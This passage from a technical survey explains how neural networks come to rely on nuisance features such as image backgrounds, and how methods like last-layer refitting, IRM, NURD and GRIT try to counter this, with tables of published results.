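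Removing the nuisance is not always a fair test, because a blank area can also mislead a network. In the pairs of digits and photographs, a black square looks more like a one than a zero, since a one has fewer white pixels. Refitting the last layer avoids this problem. Kirichenko and colleagues do this with a procedure they call deep feature reweighting. They train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and take held-out examples with known nuisance values. They keep every example from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others, then fit a logistic regression to the frozen representation, with a penalty that tends to remove irrelevant features. They repeat the fit ten times with different balanced samples and average the weights.

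The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. The task for the sentence pairs is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from the other, and negation words correlate with contradiction. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

| | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Group DRO |
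|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity photographs | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Online comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Refitting a single layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the datasets and somewhat worse on the sentence pairs. In-distribution accuracy fell, for example from 98.1 to 94.2 percent on Waterbirds, as expected when a classifier stops using a nuisance that usually predicts the label.

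The results were more mixed for pairs of images. Kirichenko and colleagues put a zero or a one above a second image, which was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in every training example, worst-group accuracy was zero in all three versions. Refitting the last layer recovered the core feature well for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks, the version Shah and colleagues used. At least part of the fault in that version was therefore in the features. When the top digit matched the label in 99 or 95 percent of training examples, refitted networks did nearly as well as one trained on the core feature alone, even for cars and trucks. A few exceptions in the training set were enough for the network to learn the core feature, but its last layer did not rely on that feature until it was refitted.

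In a test on images whose shape and texture conflicted, refitting the last layer also gave only part of the improvement that training a whole network gave. A standard image classifier judged 21.4 percent of the images by shape. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 percent, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4 percent.

### What robust training changes

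If ordinary features are good enough, methods that train the whole network for robustness may mainly be improving the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the last layers of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, refitting raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 68.8 to 91.1 percent, while that of group DRO went from 90.6 to 90 percent. Across six datasets, which also included satellite images and chest X-rays, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training. Except on the satellite images, where the held-out data came from later years than the training data, refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, because their last layers were already close to optimal.

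Weight decay had a similar effect. On the celebrity photographs, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about five points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards. This fits the margin explanation of why networks rely on a nuisance, since weight size affected how the last layer used the features more than it affected which features the network had.

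However, the Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about training under a correlation than it seems, because the networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. Izmailov and colleagues took a network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer to balanced data, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2 percent. Training the features on Waterbirds as well raised this only to 92.9 percent. So the core features came mostly from the earlier training, where land and water backgrounds were not a proxy for the label. On the other datasets, training on the target data improved the features more.

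### Two later limits

In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) started from random weights instead. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy on birds against the unusual background only from 67.4 to 73.3 percent. Group DRO, the best of the other methods they tried, reached 76.7 percent. Their network was smaller than the one Kirichenko and colleagues used, so the lack of pretraining may not explain the whole difference in results. But when neither refitting nor robust training reaches high accuracy, the features are a likely cause.

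Chew and Wang trace part of the problem to average pooling, the step in which many convolutional networks average each feature map over all positions in the image. A feature map might respond to a digit in the top half of an image and to a truck in the bottom half. Pooling combines the two responses into a single number, so the last layer can't weight them separately. The last layer could still subtract the digit's contribution if another unit responded to the digit and the truck in a different proportion, so mixed units alone don't make refitting that layer useless.

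One test replaced either the core part or the nuisance part of an image with that of another image and measured how much the network's output changed. The core part accounted for 69.9 percent of the total change after ordinary training and 81.6 percent after refitting the last layer. Replacing average pooling with a learned weighting of positions, fitted on the same balanced data as the last layer, raised the share to 95.2 percent, close to the 95.6 percent for a network trained without any correlation. The core feature was therefore present in the feature maps, one step before the representation that the last layer receives. The learned pooling gave little advantage on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

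Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined the more surprising claim that refitting the last layer helps even when the held-out data have the same imbalance as the training data. They first suspected that the explanation was neural collapse, in which a network maps all training examples of a class to nearly the same representation. A last layer fitted to such representations would learn little about the unusual examples, but held-out examples would still be spread out, so refitting on them could help. However, collapse did not occur on any of their four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

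Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of unusual to ordinary examples separately for the two stages, and gave the ordinarily trained networks the held-out data too, so that both methods used the same amount of data. Refitting helped substantially only when its data were better balanced than the original training set, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. The earlier gains came from hidden improvements in balance or from comparison with a poorly trained network. Refitting is therefore not a solution in itself, but the results support the original diagnosis. A refitted last layer did about as well as a whole network trained at the same balance, which would be hard to explain if the imbalanced training had left the features much worse.

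### Invariant risk minimisation

When the fault is in the features, the representation itself has to change. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for this in 2019. It uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, where the nuisance relates to the label differently. If Φ is the representation, w the last layer and R_e the average loss in environment e, IRM solves

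minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w is an optimal last layer for Φ in every training environment.

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2024) uses the closely related condition that the distribution of the label given Φ(x) is the same in every training environment. Both conditions allow the representation to contain the nuisance, as long as the same prediction remains right everywhere.

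The standard test uses coloured digits. The label is whether a digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape predicts the label 75 percent of the time. Colour matches the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in another and 10 percent in the test set. If the training environments are the same size, a classifier that uses only colour is right on 85 percent of the training images, but on only 10 percent of the test images. It can't be optimal in both training environments, because its confidence should be 80 percent in one and 90 percent in the other. For a classifier that uses only shape, the right confidence is 75 percent in both. IRM therefore favours the shape classifier, which is ten points less accurate in training but still right on 75 percent of the test images.

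Solving this problem exactly is difficult because it requires finding the best last layer in every environment for each candidate representation. The usual approximation, IRMv1, multiplies the network's output by a number s and penalises the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to s at s = 1. If the slope is not zero, rescaling the output would reduce the loss in that environment, so the current last layer is not optimal there.

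Toyota and Fukumizu prove that the exact version minimises the loss in the worst environment under certain conditions:

- Any representation that meets the condition in the training environments must also meet it in all others. If colour matched the label 85 percent of the time in both training environments, IRM would have no reason to reject it.
- The training environments must together cover all values of the core features.
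- The representation must have at least as many dimensions as the core features.
- For classification, the core features must leave some doubt about the label.

The last condition holds for the coloured digits because of the flipped labels, but it excludes tasks where the core feature determines the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so IRM may still work without them. But Toyota and Fukumizu cite a 2021 example by Kamath and colleagues in which the exact solution does not minimise the worst-case loss.

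Fitting the training data perfectly causes a further problem for IRMv1. If a network memorises its exceptions, its loss and the slope of that loss are nearly zero in every environment, so the penalty vanishes even though the network relies on the nuisance. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, point out that this becomes more likely as the number of inputs grows.

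Aubin and colleagues, who include three of IRM's inventors, built six small linear problems to test such methods. Three are rotated copies of the other three, in which each input mixes core features with nuisances. They shuffled the nuisance across test examples and compared each method with an oracle whose training data also had the nuisance shuffled. With three environments, IRMv1 came close to the oracle only on a regression problem and its rotated copy. In one environment of that problem, the squared error was 1.62 for ordinary training, 0.20 for IRMv1 and 0.05 for the oracle. On a version of cows and camels where the background was a hundred times larger than the animal, IRMv1 and ordinary training both misclassified 40 to 50 percent of test examples, and the oracle made no errors.

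On the third problem, IRMv1 was also near chance with three environments but approached the oracle with about six. That problem had five nuisance inputs whose relation to the label changed between environments. With few environments, some combination of these inputs predicts the label in every environment, and IRMv1 can use it. Excluding every such combination takes about one more environment than there are nuisance inputs. The backgrounds of photographs vary in far more than five ways, so photographs could require many more environments.

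### Nuisance-randomised distillation

In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) propose a two-step method called nuisance-randomised distillation (NURD). It requires only one environment, but the nuisance must be known.

The first step makes the nuisance independent of the label by giving each training example the weight p(y) / p(y | z), where y is the label and z the nuisance. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 900 of 1,000 images with a water background show waterbirds. Each of those waterbirds gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each of the 100 landbirds a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 500. When the nuisance has too many values to count, as the border of an image does, Puli and colleagues train a model to predict the label from it and use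 the model's probabilities. They weight each example with a model trained on other examples, since a model that had memorised the label would give a useless weight. (They also tried generating new images instead of reweighting, which worked less well on real images.)

Reweighting is enough if every input depends on either the label or the nuisance, but not if some inputs mix the two. In one of their tests, y is 0 or 1, z is a(2y − 1) plus noise with variance 1, and the network receives two inputs:

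x₁ = y − z + noise with variance 9
x₂ = y + z + noise with variance 0.01.

The constant a, which sets the relation between the nuisance z and the label y, is 0.5 in training and −0.9 in the test. After reweighting, z no longer depends on y, so it acts as noise in both inputs. Since x₂ has much less noise of its own, the best linear classifier gives it about 4.6 times the weight of x₁, and the classifier's score is roughly 5.6y + 3.6z plus noise. The classifier is right about 71 percent of the time on the reweighted data. In the test, z is on average 1.8 lower when y is 1 than when y is 0. The score should be higher when y is 1, but it is now about 0.9 lower on average (5.6 − 3.6 × 1.8 ≈ −0.9), and accuracy falls to about 46 percent.

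The second step, distillation, prevents this. It looks for a representation r(x) that predicts the label as well as possible on the reweighted data, on the condition that y and z remain independent once r(x) is known. The score above fails this condition, because knowing z would help to work out how much of the score came from y. The sum x₁ + x₂ meets it, since z cancels and leaves 2y plus noise. In training, the condition becomes a penalty:

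maximise E[log p(y | r(x))] − λ I(y; z | r(x)),

where I is the mutual information between label and nuisance given the representation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier built on any representation that meets the condition does at least as well as one that ignores the input, however the relation between nuisance and label changes. They measure this by the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, on a log scale, rather than by accuracy.

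In their experiments, the nuisance matched the label in about 90 percent of training images, and this relationship was reversed in the test set. For Waterbirds and the chest X-rays, they used only the border of each image as the nuisance. The X-rays came from two collections, one of which supplied most of the pneumonia cases. The table also includes the Gaussian test above.

| | Training distribution, ordinary | Training distribution, NURD | Shifted test, ordinary | Shifted test, NURD |
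|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs | 84% | 71% | 39% | 58% |
| Coloured digits | 90% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 85% | 66% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 75% | 37% | 61% |

NURD reached the highest accuracy possible from shape alone on the coloured digits, but on Waterbirds it was seven points below a network trained with balanced backgrounds. Its accuracy on the X-rays was still low for diagnosis, though the border may have reflected only some of the differences between the two collections.

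### What full invariance can cost

In the Gaussian test, x₁ + x₂ is the only weighted sum invariant to z, apart from rescaling. It is right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the best linear classifier on the reweighted data. The invariant sum is less accurate because it has to give the noisy x₁ as much weight as the precise x₂, which discards much of the information x₂ contains about the label. But it does protect against changes in a, which make the more accurate classifier fail.

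A variation on the example shows that invariance can also reduce accuracy without adding any protection. The label is −1 or +1, and the nuisance is the light (day or night), which the input shows directly. The input also contains a measurement of the label, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 by day and 2 by night. The sign of the measurement matches the label 98 percent of the time by day and 69 percent by night, regardless of which label is more common at night.

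A fully invariant representation must have the same distribution by day and by night for each label. Any classifier built on it is equally accurate in both, so its accuracy can't exceed 69 percent even by day. A representation that keeps both the measurement and the light doesn't have this limit. It also meets NURD's condition, because it already includes the light, so learning the light again adds no information about the label. Puli and colleagues point out more generally that information about the nuisance can help to extract the label from the rest of the input.

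Their working version of NURD lacks this advantage. They found that training with the penalty above could get stuck at representations that contain only the nuisance, so in practice they penalise I([y, r(x)]; z), the information that the label and representation together contain about the nuisance. This penalty is zero only if the representation is also independent of the nuisance. In the day and night example, a strong enough penalty would therefore reduce daytime accuracy to 69 percent.

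### Learning invariance from matched pairs

One can also show a learner directly what to ignore, with pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance, such as the same bird on land and on water. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, use such pairs to remove directions from a frozen representation. They subtract the representations of the two members of each pair, giving differences δ₁ to δ_k, and compute

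Σ = (1/k) Σ_j δ_j δ_jᵀ.

The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which the pairs differ most. GRIT removes the first r of them from every representation, then fits a last layer to what remains. If the representation consists of one core feature and one nuisance, perfect pairs differ only in the nuisance, so removing one direction leaves only the core feature.

Real pairs also differ slightly in other ways, which can tilt the estimated directions. Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that grows with the noise in the pairs, relative to the variation along the nuisance direction that varies least, and shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Removing too few directions leaves some of the nuisance available, while removing too many can discard core features.

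An older approach, the consistency penalty, instead adds the squared difference between each pair's predictions to the loss. This discourages the model from using any direction in which the pairs differ, including directions in which they differ only through noise. Bai and colleagues compared the two approaches using frozen features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. They used 256 pairs for the coloured digits and 240 for Waterbirds. The table gives test accuracy for the digits and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds.

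| | Coloured digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Group DRO | 30.9% | 79.8% |
| Ordinary training with consistency penalty | 57.2% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary training with GRIT | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| IRMv1 with GRIT | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO with GRIT | 68.0% | 81.9% |

IRMv1 did much better than ordinary training on the coloured digits, the problem its inventors designed it for, but worse on Waterbirds. Group DRO was far stronger on Waterbirds than on the digits. GRIT improved every method in the table on both datasets, which suggests that pairs supply information the other methods lack. Because the features were frozen throughout, the large gains over ordinary training are further evidence that a last layer can misuse a representation that already contains the core feature.

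### What each method needs to know

Every method that beats ordinary training here uses information beyond inputs and labels. The theorem in *Nuisances via Negativa* implies that a single biased dataset isn't enough to identify which feature is the nuisance.

| Method | Extra information |
|---|---|
| Last-layer refitting | a small held-out set, balanced across labels and nuisance values |
| Group DRO | the nuisance value of every training example |
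| IRM | several environments in which the nuisance relates differently to the label |
| NURD | the nuisance for every training example, such as the border of an image, but not at test time |
| GRIT | pairs that differ only in the nuisance |

The held-out set is probably the easiest of these to obtain when the nuisance is simple to label. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all competing methods already use such labels to choose their settings, so refitting often needs no extra data. Environments can be harder to obtain. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) point out that collecting data from several environments can cost as much as labelling it. They use records such as the camera or region as a rough substitute, but distinguishing two regions doesn't help if both have the same mixture of birds and backgrounds.

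Another option is to destroy the core feature. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues scramble the patches of an image, which removes the animal's shape but keeps much of the background. A model that can still predict the label from the scrambled image must be using the nuisance, and its predictions can supply the weights for NURD. This method instead requires knowing which changes will destroy the core feature.

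Information about one nuisance may not help with another. Bai and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. With 256 pairs that varied only the background, GRIT raised accuracy after a background shift from 45.4 to 88.5 percent but lowered accuracy after an object shift from 76.0 to 68.4 percent. The classifier apparently relied less on the background and more on the object. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7 percent with these pairs, 43.8 percent with pairs that varied only the object, and 71.9 percent with an equal mix of the two.

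## How a network absorbs a nuisance that says nothing about the label

In the failures described so far, the nuisance predicted the label during training, so using it could improve the network's predictions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show in *Feature Contamination* that networks with ReLU units can learn a nuisance even when it is independent of the label, and then do badly when it takes unseen values. They call this effect feature contamination.

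### A task with an uninformative background

Zhang and colleagues build each input from many features. Each feature is a fixed direction m_j of length 1, at right angles to all the others. For a label y of +1 or −1, the input is

x = Σ_core y z_j m_j + Σ_background z_j m_j,

where the strengths z_j are independent random numbers. The core features change sign with the label and the background features do not. In training, every strength lies between 0 and 1. In the test, the core strengths have the same distribution as before, but the background strengths lie between −1 and 0.

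This design rules out several familiar explanations for failure. The background is independent of the label, so there is no correlation between them to exploit. The core features fully determine the label, so they are enough to predict it. And because the directions are orthogonal, a linear transformation could remove the background without affecting the core.

The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and computes

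h(x) = Σ_k a_k ReLU(w_k · x).

Each output weight a_k is fixed at +1/m or −1/m, chosen at random. Stochastic gradient descent with weight decay adjusts the hidden weights w_k to reduce the hinge loss max(1 − y h(x), 0), which is zero for any example whose margin y h(x) is at least 1.

### Why the background does not cancel out

A neuron with a positive output weight raises the score for the class y = +1, so that is its own class. For a neuron with a negative output weight, it is y = −1. Each example with a margin below 1 changes the weights of every neuron that fires for it. An example from the neuron's own class adds a small multiple of x to w_k, and an example from the other class subtracts one. The average push on the neuron's weight for background feature j is therefore proportional to

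E[s · f · z_j],

where s is +1 for the neuron's own class and −1 for the other, and f is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the classes are balanced and the average background strength is 0.5. A linear unit responds to every example, so its own class contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the other class contributes −0.25, which cancel. A ReLU neuron that fires only for its own class receives only the 0.25. For a core feature, the contributions from the two classes have the same sign, because the feature changes sign along with s.

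| | Push on a core feature | Push on a background feature |
|---|---|---|
| Linear unit | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| ReLU neuron that fires only for its own class | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Learning the core features leads neurons to fire for one class. At the start, a neuron's random weights make it fire somewhat more for one class than for the other. If it fires more for its own class, the core weights strengthen this tendency as they grow, because they increase the neuron's input for its own class and decrease it for the other. Eventually the neuron fires almost only for its own class, and from then on it learns each background feature as fast as each core feature.

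One can also think of the background as a substitute for a bias, the constant that most networks add to a neuron's input. The push on a bias would be E[s · f]. A background feature whose average strength is 0.5 regardless of the label gets half of that push, so it acts as a noisy constant.

### From contaminated neurons to a higher loss

Zhang and colleagues prove four results for large networks of this kind, each with high probability over the random starting weights:

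- After enough training, a fixed share of the neurons fire for nearly every example of one class and almost never for the other.
- In these neurons, the background weights add up to about as much as the core weights, apart from logarithmic factors.
- The training loss approaches zero, but the loss after the shift stays at a constant size, again apart from logarithmic factors.
- If the ReLUs are replaced with the identity function, which makes the network linear, the background weights stay about as small as they were at the start.

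The third result concerns the hinge loss, which can be high even when every prediction is right. To see how, let C be what the core features contribute to the input of the neurons for the correct class, and B what the background contributes. Neurons for the other class receive B − C. If all the neurons for a class are alike, the margin is

ReLU(C + B) − ReLU(B − C).

With C = 0.75 and B = 0.25, the margin is 1 and the loss is zero. When the background changes sign, B becomes −0.25, so the margin falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.5, but the prediction is still correct. If B falls to −0.75 or below, all the neurons output zero and the network can't distinguish the classes. In this simplified network, the shift can therefore reduce the margin to zero but can't make it negative. Misclassification requires something else, such as an output bias that determines the prediction when the hidden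 neurons output zero.

### Which assumptions the result needs

The effect of a shift depends heavily on its direction. In the same simplified network, a stronger background of the original sign would increase the margin, up to a limit of 1.5. The theorem uses a sign flip, which is particularly harmful. Many real background changes probably do less damage, because they raise some features and lower others.

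The result also requires the background to have a non-zero average in training. With the average subtracted, the background strengths would range from −0.5 to 0.5, and their effects during training on a neuron that fired for every example of its own class would cancel out. Subtracting the average training image, a common first step in image recognition, centres only the input to the first layer. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the inputs to later layers usually have non-zero averages, and the same mechanism could operate there.

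Fixing the output weights matters much less. It makes the proof easier, but Zhang and colleagues also found contamination in simulations where both layers had trainable weights and biases. The simulations used AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and a core feature nonlinearly related to the label. Contamination occurred with ReLU, GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), sigmoid and tanh units, and the loss after the shift was high with all four. Since these networks had biases, the lack of one in the theoretical model can't be the only reason the neurons use the background.

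In another simulation, with 32 core and 32 background features, networks had to output the strengths of the core features instead of the label. Even when trained on this ideal representation, which contained only the core features, a ReLU network learned the background and had a high loss after the shift, whereas a linear network did not.

### Students that copy a robust teacher

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on real images. They took a pretrained network that generalised well under shifts, the teacher, and trained a second network, the student, to reproduce its representation by minimising the squared distance between the two representations. The student had the same architecture but started from random weights and was trained only on the in-distribution images. The researchers then trained a linear probe on each network's representation with in-distribution data, and tested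 both probes on in-distribution and shifted data.

The experiment covered six pretrained teachers, five of them versions of CLIP, and eight shifted datasets, five of them alternative test sets for ImageNet. The table gives three of the ImageNet comparisons, averaged over those five test sets, and the results for the other three datasets. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and the DomainNet test uses sketches. Scores are accuracy, except for iWildCam, which uses macro F1, a measure of precision and recall averaged over species.

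| | Teacher, in-distribution | Student, in-distribution | Teacher, shifted | Student, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet, largest CLIP ResNet | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet, CLIP vision transformer | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| iWildCam | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| DomainNet | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

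The clearest evidence comes from the four ResNet students on ImageNet, which were within 0.6 points of their teachers in-distribution but 8 to 12 points behind after the shifts. On the ImageNet test sets, the students still closed about half of the gap between ordinary ImageNet models of the same in-distribution accuracy and the teachers. The vision transformer, iWildCam and DomainNet students are harder to interpret, because they were already well behind their teachers in-distribution.

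Zhang and colleagues argue that correlations can't explain the gap, because any misleading correlation in the teacher's representation should affect both teacher and student. But the student can find its own shortcuts, such as detecting grass to reproduce a response that the teacher bases on a cow's shape.

They also reject the explanation that CLIP did well because its training data resembled the test sets. They cite an earlier experiment, led by Mayilvahanan, in which CLIP kept much of its robustness when trained without images very similar to the test images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later found that at least 6.4 percent of the images in that reduced training set were still drawings, paintings or other renditions.

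They therefore trained CLIP on 57 million natural images without renditions and compared it with CLIP trained on a random sample of the same size that included renditions. Average accuracy on test sets of natural images was similar, at 36.9 and 37.6 percent. Accuracy on renditions was 22.0 percent when the training data excluded renditions and 40.7 percent when it included them. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions from 22.0 to 40.5 percent.

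The students' results partly fit this explanation. The four ResNet students trailed their teachers by 13 to 19 points on the ImageNet renditions and by 11 to 16 on sketches, but by less than 2 on new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. However, they also trailed by 5 to 8 points on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects, and by 9 to 18 on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because earlier networks misclassified them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP kept its robustness on such photographs when they removed renditions from its training data, so exposure to renditions can't explain these gaps.

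The experiment is good evidence that training a student to match a robust representation on a limited set of images isn't enough to make the student robust. It is weaker evidence that feature contamination is the cause, because a student could differ from its teacher on unfamiliar images for several reasons.

### Signs of contamination in deep networks

Two findings by Zhang and colleagues support contamination more directly. Neurons in trained students responded more selectively to particular classes than neurons in random networks, and this selectivity fell on shifted images. Both findings fit the theory, in which a neuron learns to fire for one class and a change in the background then reduces its input. However, in the later blocks of a ResNet and throughout a vision transformer, neurons already fired at very different rates for different classes before training, so training is not the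 only source of the asymmetry.

Second, they added a brick-red border to the CIFAR-10 training photographs. The border had no relation to the label and left the photographs intact. They then visualised what the filters in a late layer of a ResNet trained on these images responded to. The visualisations contained much more red than those from a network trained on the original photographs. The border had clearly affected the learned features, though the visualisations don't measure how much it would reduce accuracy.

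Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on diverse data helps because it leads a network to represent nuisances linearly, rather than because it removes them. A later layer could then subtract or ignore the nuisance without disturbing the core features. Their evidence is preliminary. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a linear classifier trained to identify an image's style misclassified 0.06 and 0.19 percent of images using the features of two CLIP networks, and 1.02 percent using those of an ordinarily trained network. Accuracy on sketches, which were held out from training, was 91.6 and 85.7 percent for the CLIP networks and 76.5 percent for the ordinary one.

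The ordering fits the conjecture, but an error of 1 percent means style was almost linearly separable in the ordinary network too. CLIP also probably saw many sketches in pretraining, which could explain its higher accuracy even if it represented style the same way as the ordinary network.

### A nuisance that never changes

In the contamination model, the background varies across training images. If it has only one value during training, the network's inductive bias alone determines how the network responds when that value changes. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, using inputs made of bits that are +1 or −1. They freeze one bit at +1 during training and test with that bit at −1.

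Suppose there are two relevant bits, x₁ is frozen at +1, and the label in training always equals x₂. Then the rule x₂ fits perfectly, and so does x₁x₂, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. So does any mixture

(1 − α) x₂ + α x₁x₂.

When the frozen bit x₁ becomes −1, the mixture outputs (1 − 2α) x₂. It ignores x₁ if α is 0, its output still has the right sign if α is below one half, and it gets every answer wrong if α is 1.

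Any function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in its largest product. The rule x₂ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2. Abbe and colleagues show that several kinds of network tend to learn the function that fits the training data with the least weight on high-degree products. In this example, those networks learn x₂, which does not depend on the frozen bit.

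The reason is easiest to see in a random features model, a network whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so that training changes only the output weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data. With d input bits, a product of k bits is only weakly present in the random features, so representing it requires output weights with a squared length of the order of d^k. If the constants are equal, the squared length needed for the mixture above is about proportional to (1 − α)²d + α²d², which is smallest at α = 1/(1 + d). With 15 input bits, α would be about 0.06. Abbe and colleagues prove that α goes to zero as the number of inputs grows, for activation functions that meet certain conditions.

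The preference for ignoring the frozen bit x₁ helps if x₁ is a nuisance, but makes every test answer wrong if the correct label is x₁x₂. In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) describe a related failure, in which data from a new domain fall in directions to which the learned features do not respond (the features' nullspace).

The preference can also cause a network to make errors on unseen combinations. In another experiment, the label was x₁x₂, and training included every combination of the two bits except the one where both are −1. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits all three training combinations and has degree 1. For the missing combination it gives −3, but the correct label is 1. Random features models and Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learned something close to this function.

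### When a network uses the frozen input anyway

A frozen input can also act as a bias, as the background did in the contamination model. Suppose the correct output is a constant c, and a linear model has a bias b and a weight w on an input frozen at 1. Only the sum b + w affects the training loss, so b and w get the same gradient. If both start at zero, each ends up at c/2. When the input then changes to −1, the output changes from c to zero.

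Extra layers can prevent this. In a deeper linear network that starts with very small weights, the frozen input's signal passes through several weights, so its contribution grows slowly at first. The last layer's bias affects the output directly and fits the constant before the other weights have grown much. Abbe and colleagues prove that the frozen input's contribution then becomes negligible in networks of two or more layers where each input has its own separate chain of weights, and in two-layer fully connected networks, under a condition on the starting weights. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper fully connected networks.

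The bias toward low-degree solutions is weaker in some other settings. Networks with four hidden layers of ordinary neurons kept part of the high-degree solution, and large learning rates could increase that part. A Transformer trained on the product of four bits, one of them frozen, almost recovered the full product when there were no other inputs. When a few irrelevant bits were added, its output no longer depended on the frozen one.

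The position of the frozen bit can also matter. Abbe and colleagues trained Transformers on the product of two of 16 bits, letting each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Without explicit position information, α was close to zero in five of eight placements of the two bits, 0.15 in a sixth, and 0.47 and 0.55 in the other two. Changing the frozen bit nearly reverses the sign of the output at 0.47 and does reverse it at 0.55. Adding explicit position information reduced α to at most 0.02 in seven placements and to 0.17 in the eighth.

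When inputs can take more than two values, the learned function can depend on the activation function. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) trained random features models to output the constant 1 while one input, x₁, was frozen at 1 and the others were drawn from a bell curve. With ReLU units, the model learned about 0.56 + 0.43x₁, close to the equal split between the constant and x₁ in the linear example. Its output falls to about 0.13 when x₁ changes to −1. With sigmoid units, the model learned about 0.99 + 0.01x₁, so the same change barely affects its output.

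A Transformer given a similar task, with inputs that were whole numbers from −2 to 2, learned the constant and ignored the frozen input. On the product x₁x₂, with inputs of −1, 0 or 1 and at least one of the two always equal to 1 in training, it learned a function of degree 4, even though the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits those data with degree 1. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that the Transformer's preference for low degree does not hold in general for inputs with more than two values. A network that ignores a bit that was frozen in training may therefore still react to changes in a brightness or angle that was frozen.

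## When invariance learned on some classes extends to others

In training sets, a nuisance often varies for some classes but hardly at all for others. Perin and Deny (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, give the example of a child who can turn a toy to see it from every side but sees heavy furniture in only a few poses. They ask whether a network that has seen most classes in every pose will recognise another class in a pose missing from that class's training images. That combination of class and pose is unseen, but here the other classes provide plenty of evidence that pose does not affect the label.

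### A digit with one missing pose

Perin and Deny rotated every image of a handwritten digit to N evenly spaced angles. They then chose one class, such as the fives, and removed all its upright images. They trained on 90 percent of the remaining images, which included fives at every angle except upright and the other digits at all angles, and used the other 10 percent as an ordinary test set. They repeated this for each of the ten digits, using a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer.

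With eight angles, all three networks did about as well on the ordinary test set as in training, but considerably worse on the missing upright digits. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, although some networks show grokking, in which accuracy on new examples rises long after the network has fitted its training set.

Accuracy on the missing pose rose with the number of angles, and with enough angles the networks recognised it. But this is weak evidence that they had learned about rotation. With 36 angles, the nearest fives in training would be tilted by only 10 degrees, compared with 45 degrees when there are eight angles, and a network could recognise an upright five from its resemblance to those slightly tilted ones.

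The test is unfair for the digits 6 and 9, because an upside-down 9 looks like an upright 6. When the upright sixes are missing, the training set contains similar images labelled 9. The same problem arises when the upright nines are missing. This ambiguity can't explain failures on the other eight digits.

### Why very wide networks behave like kernel regression

Perin and Deny explain the failure with kernel regression, which predicts from a measure of similarity between inputs, the kernel k(x, x′). For training inputs x₁ to x_n, the prediction is

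f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i).

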